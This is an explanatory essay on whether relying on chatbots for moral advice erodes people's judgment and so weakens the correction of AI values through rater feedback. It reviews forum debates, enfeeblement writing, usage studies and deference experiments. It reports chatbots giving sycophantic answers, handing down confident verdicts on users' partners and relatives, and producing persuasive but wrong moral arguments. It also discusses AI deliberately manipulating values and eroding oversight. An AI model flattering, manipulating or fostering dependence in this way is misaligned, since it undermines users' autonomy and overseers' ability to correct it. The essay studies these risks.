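# Loss of independent moral judgment through reliance on AI, and its effect on the correction of AI values

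## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

People ask AI chatbots moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, what they owe an ageing parent, or whether a division of money is fair. People also correct these systems. Users rate answers, hired raters compare them, developers write rules, critics publish complaints and legislators pass laws, but all of this depends on somebody first noticing that a moral answer is wrong. A worry in AI safety is that relying on AI for moral advice could weaken people's own judgment. They would then notice fewer of the systems' moral errors, developers would correct later systems less, and those systems would advise people who are less able to catch their mistakes.

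In this argument, moral judgment means deciding what is right, wrong, fair or owed in a particular case, which includes seeing which features of the case matter. Value correction means finding moral errors in an AI system's outputs and changing the system, or its successor, to make fewer of them.

In an invented case, Ana's mother has died and left her house in equal shares to her three children. Ana's brother thinks he should get more because he gave up four years of paid work to nurse their mother. Ana asks a chatbot whether the equal split is fair. It answers yes, because the will is clear and her brother chose to help. She accepts this with some relief, and the family sells the house. Over the next two years she asks the chatbot similar questions and gets out of the habit of puzzling over them herself. Then an aunt needs daily care. The chatbot recommends that Ana's sister provide it,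 since she lives nearest and earns least, so the arrangement costs the family least. Nobody has asked the sister. Ana would once have noticed that straight away, but now she reads a clear, well-organised answer and clicks the thumbs-up beneath it. The company trains its next model on her click and millions of others, and that model becomes very slightly more likely to assign care by cost alone.

A single click changes almost nothing, so the argument requires a great many people to miss the same kind of thing. At least the first step of the argument resembles something researchers look for in real conversations. The classification scheme in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a category called value judgment distortion, in which a chatbot changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that do not reflect the user's authentic values. This includes cases where the user adopts the chatbot's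 confident moral evaluations without examining them.

The end of the story depends on how developers make a model. They first train a very large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it by human authors, and the model picks up the moral views in that text along with everything else. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the fact that human values get deliberate attention only later, once the core capabilities are in place. In this later stage, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers can add clicks like Ana's to these comparisons. They train a second model, the preference model, to predict the choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. They also write documents that set out how the chatbot should behave, and use them to guide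 or grade the training. The preference model learns about fairness only through what raters approve of, so if raters approve of a moral error, training treats it as a good answer.

### The five links

Laid out as separate claims, with a short name for each, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reliance: people routinely bring moral questions to AI systems and follow the answers.
2. Erosion: this weakens their unaided moral judgment, that is, the judgment they form without AI advice on the case at hand.
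3. Detection: people with weaker judgment notice fewer of the moral errors in AI answers.
4. Transmission: errors that nobody notices carry over into the training of later models.
5. Growth: the later models weaken people's judgment further, so that the effect gets larger from round to round.

The argument requires that people ask chatbots moral questions and follow the answers, and also that asking replaces their own thinking, which is harder to observe. Someone who works out an answer before asking, or who argues with the reply, is still practicing moral judgment, possibly more than before.

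The word "atrophy" applies to erosion. The erosion claim holds only if moral judgment is a skill that fades with disuse, as the philosopher Shannon Vallor proposed under the name of moral deskilling, and if chatbots displace enough practice to matter. The second condition is far from obvious. Ana still has colleagues, neighbours and children, and most of her daily moral decisions come too quickly for her to consult anything.

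The claim about detection assumes that people use the same ability to reach a verdict and to find fault with someone else's. That seems right in the case of the aunt's care, where finding the fault meant seeing that the sister had no say. It seems less right for gross errors, since a person with weakened judgment would presumably still object to advice to steal the aunt's savings. The claim is therefore most plausible for subtle errors, especially answers that leave something out.

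Whether the loss then reaches the next model depends on whose judgment developers use. If the ratings come from the same public that has fallen out of practice, the model picks up the public's blind spots. But if a small group writes the rules and does the grading, and its members still exercise their own judgment, Ana's click may have no effect on the next model.

Growth is the most demanding condition. Reliance, erosion, detection and transmission together reduce correction, but that drop could happen once and stop. For a cycle, the worse model has to cause a further loss of judgment, and each loss has to be at least about as large as the one before; otherwise the losses shrink and eventually stop. The extreme outcome is lock-in, a state in which a population holds a value so firmly that contrary evidence no longer changes it.

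Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, the correction of AI values can get worse even if people's independent moral judgment has not eroded, because people also fail to catch errors for other reasons.

### Three ways for correction to weaken

Ana's thumbs-up could have three explanations. She may not have judged the answer at all, and taken it as right because the chatbot gave it. This is moral deference, which means adopting a verdict on an adviser's authority without being convinced by the reasons. Or she may have judged it carefully and approved because two years of similar answers had persuaded her that cost is what matters in such cases. This is a verdict shift, in which her standards have changed but she can still apply them. Or she may have tried to judge it but been unable to see that it left out consent, which still matters a great deal by her own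 standards. Only this third case is atrophy, or moral deskilling, which is a lasting loss of the ability to judge moral cases well for lack of practice.

One could tell these possibilities apart by taking the chatbot away and giving Ana new cases. If she had only been deferring, she would judge as well as she ever did. If her verdicts had shifted, she would judge coherently but reach different conclusions than before. If she had lost the skill, she would overlook things that she would agree were important once someone pointed them out.

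A developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether users are deferring to the model or have become worse at spotting flaws. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives 100 morally flawed answers, and that users stop to judge half of them and spot the flaw in 60 per cent of those, catching 30. If deference halves the share of answers they stop to judge, they catch 15. If deskilling instead halves their success rate, they also catch 15. The developer sees the same fall in complaints either way, but the two problems need largely different remedies. A prompt that makes people pause would help those who defer and do much less for those who have lost the skill.

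When many raters make scattered mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel once a developer pools the ratings. Pooling does not remove a verdict shift that a widely used chatbot has produced in all of its users, because the shift moves their judgments in the same direction. The shift also hides the errors that the chatbot is prone to make. Deskilled raters could share blind spots too, if they have all stopped practising on the same kind of case. But a verdict shift is sometimes an improvement, because a chatbot can give people good reasons to change their moral views. The shift damages correction only where it moves people towards the model's mistakes.

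The evidence for the three is uneven. Deference and verdict shift have been tested in experiments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on moral dilemmas swayed users whether or not it came with an argument, which is hard to explain if the arguments were what persuaded them. The paper suggests instead that people find a dilemma burdensome and readily take any advice that relieves them of it. On verdict shift, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot moved people's judgments of four short moral stories in a chosen direction. The change was still there 14 days later, whereas earlier work had found that conformity to other people's opinions typically fades within about three days. The experiment measured people's verdicts, and a changed verdict doesn't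 show that someone has become worse at judging.

The case for moral deskilling is mostly theoretical. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) covers moral deskilling and finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature. Deskilling gives the argument its name but therefore has the least evidence of the three kinds of loss. A reader who doubts it can still take the threat to value correction seriously because of the other two.

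### Where the worry comes from

The safety version of the worry goes back to *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, which Wei Dai, a computer engineer and early designer of digital currency, posted on the forum LessWrong (dated 16 December 2018 on the site's *Human-AI Safety* index page). Dai was writing about "aligned" AI, roughly AI that tries to do what its users want. Machine-learning systems can behave erratically on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. Aligned AI might give people so much power, or put them in such novel situations, that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer them pleasures that some part of them could not resist. It might also generate moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either because people asked for them or because it was sincerely trying to help.

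The other neglected problem was deliberate manipulation, where Dai pointed to an asymmetry between attacker and defender. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear rule for that. The same difficulty arises with unintended influence, when someone tries to tell harmful changes in moral verdicts from welcome ones.

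Ana's chatbot, which argues neatly for the cheapest arrangement, fits Dai's description of the persuasive wrong argument. Dai describes verdict shift but does not assert erosion, since nobody in his post loses an ability through lack of practice. He did recognise a version of transmission in a companion post three days earlier, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, where he considered what an AI should do if the people it learns from become corrupted. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, summarises his proposal. The AI would in practice learn a lot from real people, but would ultimately answer to "idealized" people who live in a safe and familiar environment, and would ignore real people's preferences when they conflict with those of the idealized people. This would prevent transmission by giving the AI a standard other than current opinion, though it is unclear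 how anyone would consult the idealized people.

Shah and Dai debated several of the cruxes in the replies to Dai's posts. Shah thought the analogy between people and machine-learning systems was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to tell when an argument is leading them astray. Dai answered that explicit reasoning might reach correct judgments given enough time and friendly discussion, but can go wrong for long stretches on the way. He granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree, but he doubted that this safeguard would hold against an adviser far better than any human at finding persuasive arguments. Shah agreed, on balance, that arguments can be both extremely persuasive and wrong, but noted how well human reasoning has coped with conditions very different from those in which it evolved.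 The possibility of erosion adds a question that neither of them asked, which is what happens to the check between intuition and reasoning if people stop using it.

Another commenter asked how a person's values can be wrong if those values are themselves the standard. On this view, if Ana sincerely approves of the care arrangement, there is no error left to detect. Dai replied that values make sense only over a limited range of situations and that philosophical reflection can help to extend them. The atrophy argument requires only some standard apart from what people happen to approve today. A natural candidate is what the same people would say if they were in practice, knew the facts and had no AI advice on the case. By that test, Ana's approval is a mistake if she lost the skill or never looked. The test is less decisive if her standards themselves have shifted, because it is unclear whether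 the verdict should come from Ana as she was before the two years or as she was after them.

A third participant, who worked on getting AI systems to do what their users intend, accepted that people behave badly on some inputs and disagreed with Dai mainly about how urgent the problem was and who should work on it. Shah wrote in the newsletter that the problems are real and neglected. He was pessimistic about building safe AI that did not rely on people making philosophical progress themselves, and he hoped instead to train the humans who supervise AI not to have these weaknesses. If relying on AI does erode moral judgment, that training may be harder to do, because it depends on the judgment that is declining. But if training can make supervisors wiser, it can presumably also keep them practiced in using their judgment. In a November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai still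 included unintentional manipulation of humans by AI among the problems that decision-makers have trouble understanding. He said he felt somewhat hopeless about changing that, but saw future AI advisors as one possible source of hope.

The idea of erosion comes from a different line of thought, about human "enfeeblement". The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave it its best-known form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In Russell (2022), *If We Succeed*, he imagines people "progressively enfeebled as machines take over the management of our entire civilization", and compares this to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everyone. He thinks the cause would be a loss of incentive. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he estimates that humans have spent about a trillion person-years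 learning to be competent, and says they did it because they had to. Without that need, he expects the culture of learning to decay quickly unless people take steps to preserve it. He thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But because exertion is tiring, he suspects people will build machines that help a little more than they should.

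Russell is talking about competence in general and doesn't treat moral judgment separately. He comes close to the later steps of the argument in two places. His preferred design has machines learn what people want from how they behave, so the quality of that behaviour matters a good deal. He also warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, comes closer when he asks how children who never need a job would become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want AIs to do. Nobody in the conversation connects this to the training of the next model.

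Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people stand to lose the capacity to care, which he breaks down into skills that last only as long as people practise them. One of these is putting a vague sense that something is off into words that others can act on. He gives the example of the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women to organise against mistreatment at work. This skill matters for value correction because an error that people feel but cannot name is unlikely to reach a developer in a usable form. Rousse calls care morally neutral (drug cartels care about their operations too), so losing it is not the same as losing moral judgment. His account is philosophical and includes no measurements. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, assert erosion and detection more or less outright, saying that people who hand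 over financial, career and relationship decisions may lose the ability to recognise when an AI recommendation is inappropriate. They also describe a feedback loop, but in theirs lost skill leads to greater dependence and then to further loss of skill, even if the models get no worse.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. It is a position paper about people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. It starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that long use of AI degrades the abilities that oversight requires. They add a step that the enfeeblement writers leave out, which is that developers commonly train models on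 human feedback, so degraded oversight can affect training and reinforce itself. They present this as a potential loop that nobody has yet observed.

Their subject, though, is oversight of tasks such as writing software, and extending it to moral judgment is an assumption. The differences between the two could make the argument stronger or weaker. A programmer who misses a bug may learn of it when the program crashes. If Ana misses an unfairness to her sister, her sister may feel hurt and say nothing, so noticing moral errors depends more on someone's judgment. But Ana may also get more practice than any operator of an automated system, because she still lives among people she has obligations to, while a programmer who delegates all the coding stops coding.

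## How often do people hand moral questions to AI?

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, is the largest study of whether people make a habit of taking moral questions to a chatbot. It analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, drawn at random from consumer use between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from the models' ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

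### What counted as handing over a moral judgment

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated them for three kinds of risk. "Reality distortion potential" is the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs. "Action distortion potential" arises when a user leaves value-laden actions to the chatbot, for instance by having it write every message to an estranged brother. "Value judgment distortion potential", the most relevant here, arises when users delegate moral judgments, or their understanding of their own values, to the chatbot.

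The table gives its four levels, with frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study. The examples for the two upper levels come from the researchers' rating scheme, and the examples for the two lower levels are invented.

| Level | What happens in the conversation | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot helps users work out their own values and offers several perspectives | Ana asks about the will, and the chatbot asks what she thinks her brother's four years were worth | about 98 in 100 |
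| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the chatbot's opinion on values but keeps the final say | Ana asks whether the chatbot finds the equal split fair, and rejects part of the answer | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgments, and the chatbot becomes the arbiter of right and wrong | "tell me if I'm a good person" | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user leaves moral judgment to the chatbot as a rule | "I only trust your ethical guidance" | 1 in 2,100 |

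Severe cases of each of the three kinds of risk made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. For value judgments, 7,883 conversations, about 1 in 190, were at the moderate or severe level.

The researchers measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user's own values are, so they could not tell whether a chatbot's verdict had displaced those values. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what patients understand about their own health. That makes harm possible, but whether it happens depends on how the doctor behaves. Likewise, someone who asks Claude for a verdict may get one that fits their values.

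This weakens the argument about atrophy less than it might seem to, since good advice can displace practice just as bad advice can. A bigger limitation is that the ratings don't measure ability. *Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, and notes that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. People who navigate by GPS, for example, have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. The paper makes an exception for skills that people need to sense what they value, which presumably include moral judgment, but it did not test whether anyone had lost such a skill.

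The ratings are also rough. A human rater scored 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5's scores matched exactly in 74 per cent of the 350 ratings and were within one level in 96 per cent. One-level errors matter because mild cases are three times as common as moderate ones, and moderate ones are ten times as common as severe ones. If the model rated even a few per cent of the moderate cases one level too high, the severe rate would be noticeably too high. The order of magnitude is probably right, but I would not rely on the difference between 1 in 2,100 and, say, 1 in 1,500.

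The category is too broad to measure moral reliance well, because it includes verdicts on spending habits, gaming and spiritual destiny, which are matters of value but often not of right and wrong. It is also too narrow, because the model rated each conversation in isolation. Ana asked one question at a time over two years, and the model might have rated any one of those exchanges as mild or none. The study is therefore better at detecting people who rely heavily on Claude within one long conversation than people who consult it briefly every week.

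### Verdicts on other people

Risk was highest in conversations on personal topics. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion (Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5 per cent). The rate was roughly 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use. The 8 per cent figure doesn't measure how often people rely on Claude for moral judgment, because it also includes people who picked up a false belief or had Claude write their messages.

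In the summaries of the 7,883 value-judgment conversations, people most often wanted an assessment of somebody in their lives, such as a partner, a parent or a colleague. Many also asked whether their own conduct was acceptable, or whether a relationship had a future. Claude most often responded by judging people's character, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", but it also gave instructions, ruled on particular acts and said what someone deserved. In one group of conversations, it divided up the blame in percentages. In a group about marriages, users made remarks such as "I can't think for myself anymore". These remarks are poor evidence of a lasting loss of independent judgment, because users made them in distress and the phrases in these summaries are illustrative rather than verbatim.

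Nearly all of these users asked for a verdict, and few disputed the one they got. The method partly explains why so few did. A conversation counts as moderate or severe only if the user treats the chatbot as an arbiter, which would tend to exclude people who argued with it.

Results differed in a broader sample. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships and in an average of 15 per cent of those on other topics.

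Pushback isn't always a sign of independent judgment. Claude gave sycophantic answers, which agree with or praise the user too readily, in 18 per cent of guidance conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. Some users supplied one-sided detail until Claude agreed with them. People who ask "am I wrong?", a question that recurs throughout the summaries in *Who's in Charge?*, have often also reached a verdict already and want agreement. In that case the chatbot has not replaced their judgment, but it may have failed to raise objections that a franker friend would have raised.

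The researchers also looked for "actualized" distortion, where the conversation contains signs that the risk had come true. They found signs of this for false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no cases for value judgments.

That zero is weak evidence that such distortion is rare. The method depends on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a moral verdict may never reopen the chat. More importantly, people who don't notice that their sense of right and wrong has shifted can't report it. Ana approved of the plan for her aunt's care, so her conversation would have contained no sign of trouble. The researchers also had no confirmed examples to test this part of their classifier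 on. It did flag some cases in a separate set of user-rated conversations, so the zero applies only to the one-week sample.

### Users' ratings and the preference model

That separate collection contains more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average, and the pattern held across topics.

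Users may have rated these exchanges favorably because they enjoy being told what is right. Claude may also have given them good answers, since the classifier did not check whether its verdicts were sound. No one knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them to decide for themselves. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that people dislike such exchanges and would rate them poorly without being prompted.

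Ratings were well below average where the classifier found signs of actualized distortion in values or actions. This is nearly true by definition, because those signs often include regret. Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. People give the chatbot low ratings for mistakes they have noticed, but according to the atrophy argument, people who rely on AI will fail to notice them.

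Developers can train on a preference model's scores instead of raw clicks, so the researchers also tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. For each one, they sampled up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took the one the preference model scored highest. The more answers they sampled, the more strongly the preference model shaped the result.

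To see how the test works, suppose half of all possible answers to a prompt are disempowering, and a selector picks one of four random answers. If it always avoids disempowering answers when it can, it picks one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 1 time in 16. If it always picks a disempowering answer when there is one, it does so 15 times in 16. If its choice has nothing to do with disempowerment, it picks a disempowering answer half the time, however many answers it chooses from.

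The researchers ran both extreme selectors for comparison, and the standard preference model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Letting it choose from more answers did not clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering replies. So it did not show the preference for such replies that users who click thumbs-up apparently have, but it did not correct for that preference either.

Two features of the test limit what it can show. The prompts were artificial and covered all three kinds of distortion, so averaging the results could have hidden a preference for moral verdicts. The model that graded the answers also sometimes treated identical advice differently depending on whether it came with a phrase like "but you know best". When a user leaves a value judgment to the AI, the grading scheme counts a direct answer as disempowering and a refusal or a question back as acceptable. Someone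 who thinks a frank moral opinion can help the person asking will not consider every direct answer a failure.

The rated conversations also go back further than the others, so the researchers could look for a trend. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase. But the rise took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

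A shift towards personal topics explains at most part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss painful matters with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Personal conversations may also make up a larger share of the ratings because models make fewer basic mistakes, which gives people less reason to click thumbs-down on broken code. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is compatible with growing moral reliance but is only weak evidence for it.

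### Advice in general and moral advice

Surveys and usage counts often produce much larger numbers, mainly because they cover advice of any kind. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion.

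"Advice" here could mean help with choosing a phone or with deciding whether to report a friend's shoplifting, and a person who asked once counted the same as one who asked daily. Even in the United States, Canada and Britain, only 20 per cent used AI for any purpose at least once a day, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. About 93 per cent of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of these young people still have a friend with whom they can practise working out what people owe each other.

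Anthropic's study of personal guidance allows a rough estimate of how often people ask AI moral questions. It covered about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, and in roughly 6 per cent of them the user sought guidance on what to do. The four most common main topics in these guidance conversations were health (27 per cent), careers (26), relationships (12) and money (11). "Ethics" was a separate, smaller category, so it must have made up less than 11 per cent of the guidance conversations, or fewer than 1 in 150 of all the conversations in the study.

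This is an upper limit on the share of conversations that are mainly about ethics, but many moral questions come up in conversations about something else. Ana's question about the house might have counted as finance, and the one about her aunt as health or relationships. "Should I take the job?" becomes a moral question once the job means moving away from a sick parent. The share of conversations with some moral content is therefore higher than the share for ethics, and it cannot exceed 6 per cent if we count only requests for guidance. For comparison, about 2 per cent of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* had at least mild value judgment distortion potential.

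Few surveys cover moral advice specifically. One exception is *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, for which Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They balanced both samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Their main question was how often people sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from never to once a day or more. In both surveys, people who called themselves more religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, were more open to getting moral advice from AI, even though religious leaders have warned against it.

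The likely reasons matter to the argument that relying on AI weakens moral judgment. The strongest statistical link was with a general habit of seeking moral advice. Religious participants also consulted more of the 13 other sources on the list, none of which were religious or AI. A weaker link was with the belief that chatbots are an authority on moral matters. If the first pattern is typical, the people most likely to ask a chatbot also discuss moral questions with others, and AI adds to those discussions without replacing them. The second pattern is more worrying, because people who see a chatbot as an authority have less reason to check its answers. But these are correlations from two separate groups of people, each surveyed once, so they cannot show whether anyone began to ask friends less after starting to ask AI.

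Transcripts give limited evidence of whether people consult AI instead of other sources. Anthropic found that 22 per cent of people seeking guidance from Claude mentioned having turned to another source, such as family, friends or a professional. Others may have done so without mentioning it, and transcripts don't show whom people would have asked if Claude had not been available.

### Is the reliance routine, and for whom?

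For this argument, reliance counts as routine if people consult AI often enough to lose a meaningful amount of practice at moral judgment. Nobody knows how often that is. A threshold of once a month favors the argument, since a person who hands over one moral question a month still decides many others alone.

The rate per conversation limits how many people could regularly delegate value judgments to AI, though it doesn't show how many do. Suppose that 10,000 users each have 100 conversations a year (the true average may be quite different). At a rate of 1 in 190, about 5,300 of their million conversations would involve moderate or severe delegation of value judgments. Spread evenly, that is about one such conversation per user every two years, too few to be a routine for anyone. If the delegation were concentrated among users who did it once a month, there could be at most about 440 of them,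 or 4 per cent. If it were concentrated among users who did it in half of their conversations, there could be at most about 105, or 1 per cent. Including mild cases raises the monthly limit to around 16 per cent. These limits would rise in proportion if people had more conversations with chatbots, and they exclude brief questions that the classifier rated as harmless.

Requests for moral guidance are probably concentrated among some users rather than spread evenly. Anthropic describes the typical pattern as individual users repeatedly seeking guidance on emotionally charged personal decisions. Conversations in which the user seemed dependent on Claude, or treated it as an authority, were more likely to have high distortion potential. Severe dependency was rare, occurring in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

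On current evidence, a large share of people ask AI for advice, and a small group leaves much of its moral judgment to AI. The figures do not show that most users routinely rely on AI for moral judgment. They come almost entirely from Claude, whose users do an unusual amount of programming. Rates could be much higher for chatbots that people use mainly for companionship.

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, as Zheng and colleagues note, so a group making up just 1 per cent of them would be 9 million people. For value correction, though, the group's share of users matters more than its size. If 99 users in 100 still judge for themselves, plenty of people could still notice a flawed answer, unless the other 1 per cent gives most of the ratings. This is plausible because the people who click thumbs up or down are not a random sample of users, and the researchers warn that problematic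 conversations may be over-represented among those that get a rating.

Ana's habit began with a single question. None of these studies followed the same people over time, so we don't know how many people who occasionally ask AI moral questions now will develop a habit like hers, and how many will ask once or twice and go back to arguing about them with their families.

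## Do people follow AI moral advice, and do the reasons matter?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes three experiments testing whether participants in Britain followed a chatbot's advice on everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online.

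In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas of this kind, each followed by four sentences of advice. For some people the advice always favoured the selfish option, and for others it always favoured the generous one. ChatGPT wrote all of it, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. Participants then gave their own verdicts on a 100-point slider. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read generous advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference to this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as the more reliable adviser (58 against 51 out of 100).

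The second experiment gave half the participants a reason to distrust the adviser. The researchers asked 490 people for a verdict on one dilemma, then had them ask a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave sensible answers to half of them and useless answers to the rest. When someone asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, for example, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance. Participants rated this version very poorly. Everyone then saw advice on the original dilemma, taken from the first experiment but presented as AdviceAI's, and judged the dilemma again. Selfish advice moved their verdicts about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups. Generous advice moved them less, by 6 points after the sensible chatbot and 11 after the useless one. People seem to have judged each answer separately, so seeing useless answers did not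 stop them from being swayed by later advice that sounded reasonable.

### Would better reasons persuade people more?

These results have two possible explanations. People may have found the arguments convincing, since a good argument is still good when it comes from an adviser they distrust. Or they may have deferred to the adviser. If the reasons persuade people, better reasons should move them further, and a verdict with no reasons should hardly move them at all. The reasons should make little difference if people are deferring.

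Landes and colleagues ran this test in their third experiment, which had 663 participants and used only selfish advice. One group read the original arguments, for instance that the extra money could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. Another read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma so that the text was as long as the original. The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for too little.

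The bare recommendation moved people 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding arguments did not move them significantly further. Adding absurd reasons instead moved them 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, but absurd reasons were clearly less persuasive than no reasons. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it unless something looks badly wrong.

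*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* applied the same test to a far more extreme case. In May 2023, the researchers recruited 1,269 participants from a US online panel and asked them whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to his death to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, each participant read a recommendation from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The researchers left the argument in some recommendations and deleted it from others. The table gives the share of people who then judged it right to push.

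| Adviser | Argument included? | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

Participants were no more likely to follow the advice when it came with an argument than when the argument was deleted. They had noticed the arguments, because they found advice with an argument more plausible. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than people who thought the same words came from a moral adviser, even though they granted ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers interpret this as rationalisation, in which people who had followed an adviser with little authority told themselves that the advice must have been sound.

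Their suggestion that people take advice to escape the burden of a dilemma is plausible, but they measured neither distress nor relief. If they are right, advice should have the most influence on the hardest dilemmas, and there is some evidence against that. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation with four studies, Wolff (2026) gave 1,168 people, most of them students, nine dilemmas ranging from choosing between train and bus to matters of life and death. Participants followed advice about equally often at every level of difficulty. Wolff also asked how easy each decision felt, which should bear directly on the idea of escape, but the dissertation's results and discussion are inconsistent about whether advice made the hard decisions feel easier or harder.

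### How well do these experiments separate persuasion from deference?

Equal influence with and without reasons is weaker evidence for deference than it looks, partly because the estimates are imprecise. The averages that Landes and colleagues report imply a shift of about 10 points with arguments and 7 without. A rough calculation gives this 3-point gap a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the arguments may have added nothing, or they may have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The bridge experiment is stronger evidence that arguments added nothing, because it was larger and the versions without an argument had at least as much influence as those with one.

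The "good" reasons may also not have been very good. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, against 79 for the generous advice. Someone who weighs arguments carefully and finds them poor will not move much further toward the advice than someone who sees no arguments. The third experiment used only the selfish advice, so its result is consistent with participants weighing the arguments carefully as well as with participants deferring to the advice.

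The dilemmas also contained the main arguments. Participants had already read that selling the laptop online would bring in another $100, and that the choice on the bridge was between five lives and one. Advice given without a reason can prompt people to reconsider these facts and work out the argument themselves, which would be a kind of persuasion.

None of these experiments compared good reasons with plausible but flawed ones, which is their most important limitation for value correction. When a chatbot talks about sentient laptops, people need no moral skill to notice that it has malfunctioned. Ana's chatbot gave relevant reasons for its plan for her aunt's care but left out something that mattered. The experiments don't show whether people who reject absurd reasons would also notice an omission like that.

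One experiment did find that reasons matter. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity studies. The researchers gave 165 people 18 dilemmas. Except in a control group, participants heard somebody else's answers before giving their own, and 12 of these answers went against common moral opinion. Some heard them from six actors on a video call. Others heard them from a synthetic voice they took to be an AI system, either with or without a sentence or two of justification. Adding the justification increased conformity by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and brought it to about the level that the six actors produced.

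This figure is hard to interpret because the paper's measure of conformity is unclear. Under that measure, the closer participants' answers were to the control group's, the more they conformed. But people who ignored the AI altogether should also have answered much as the control group did.

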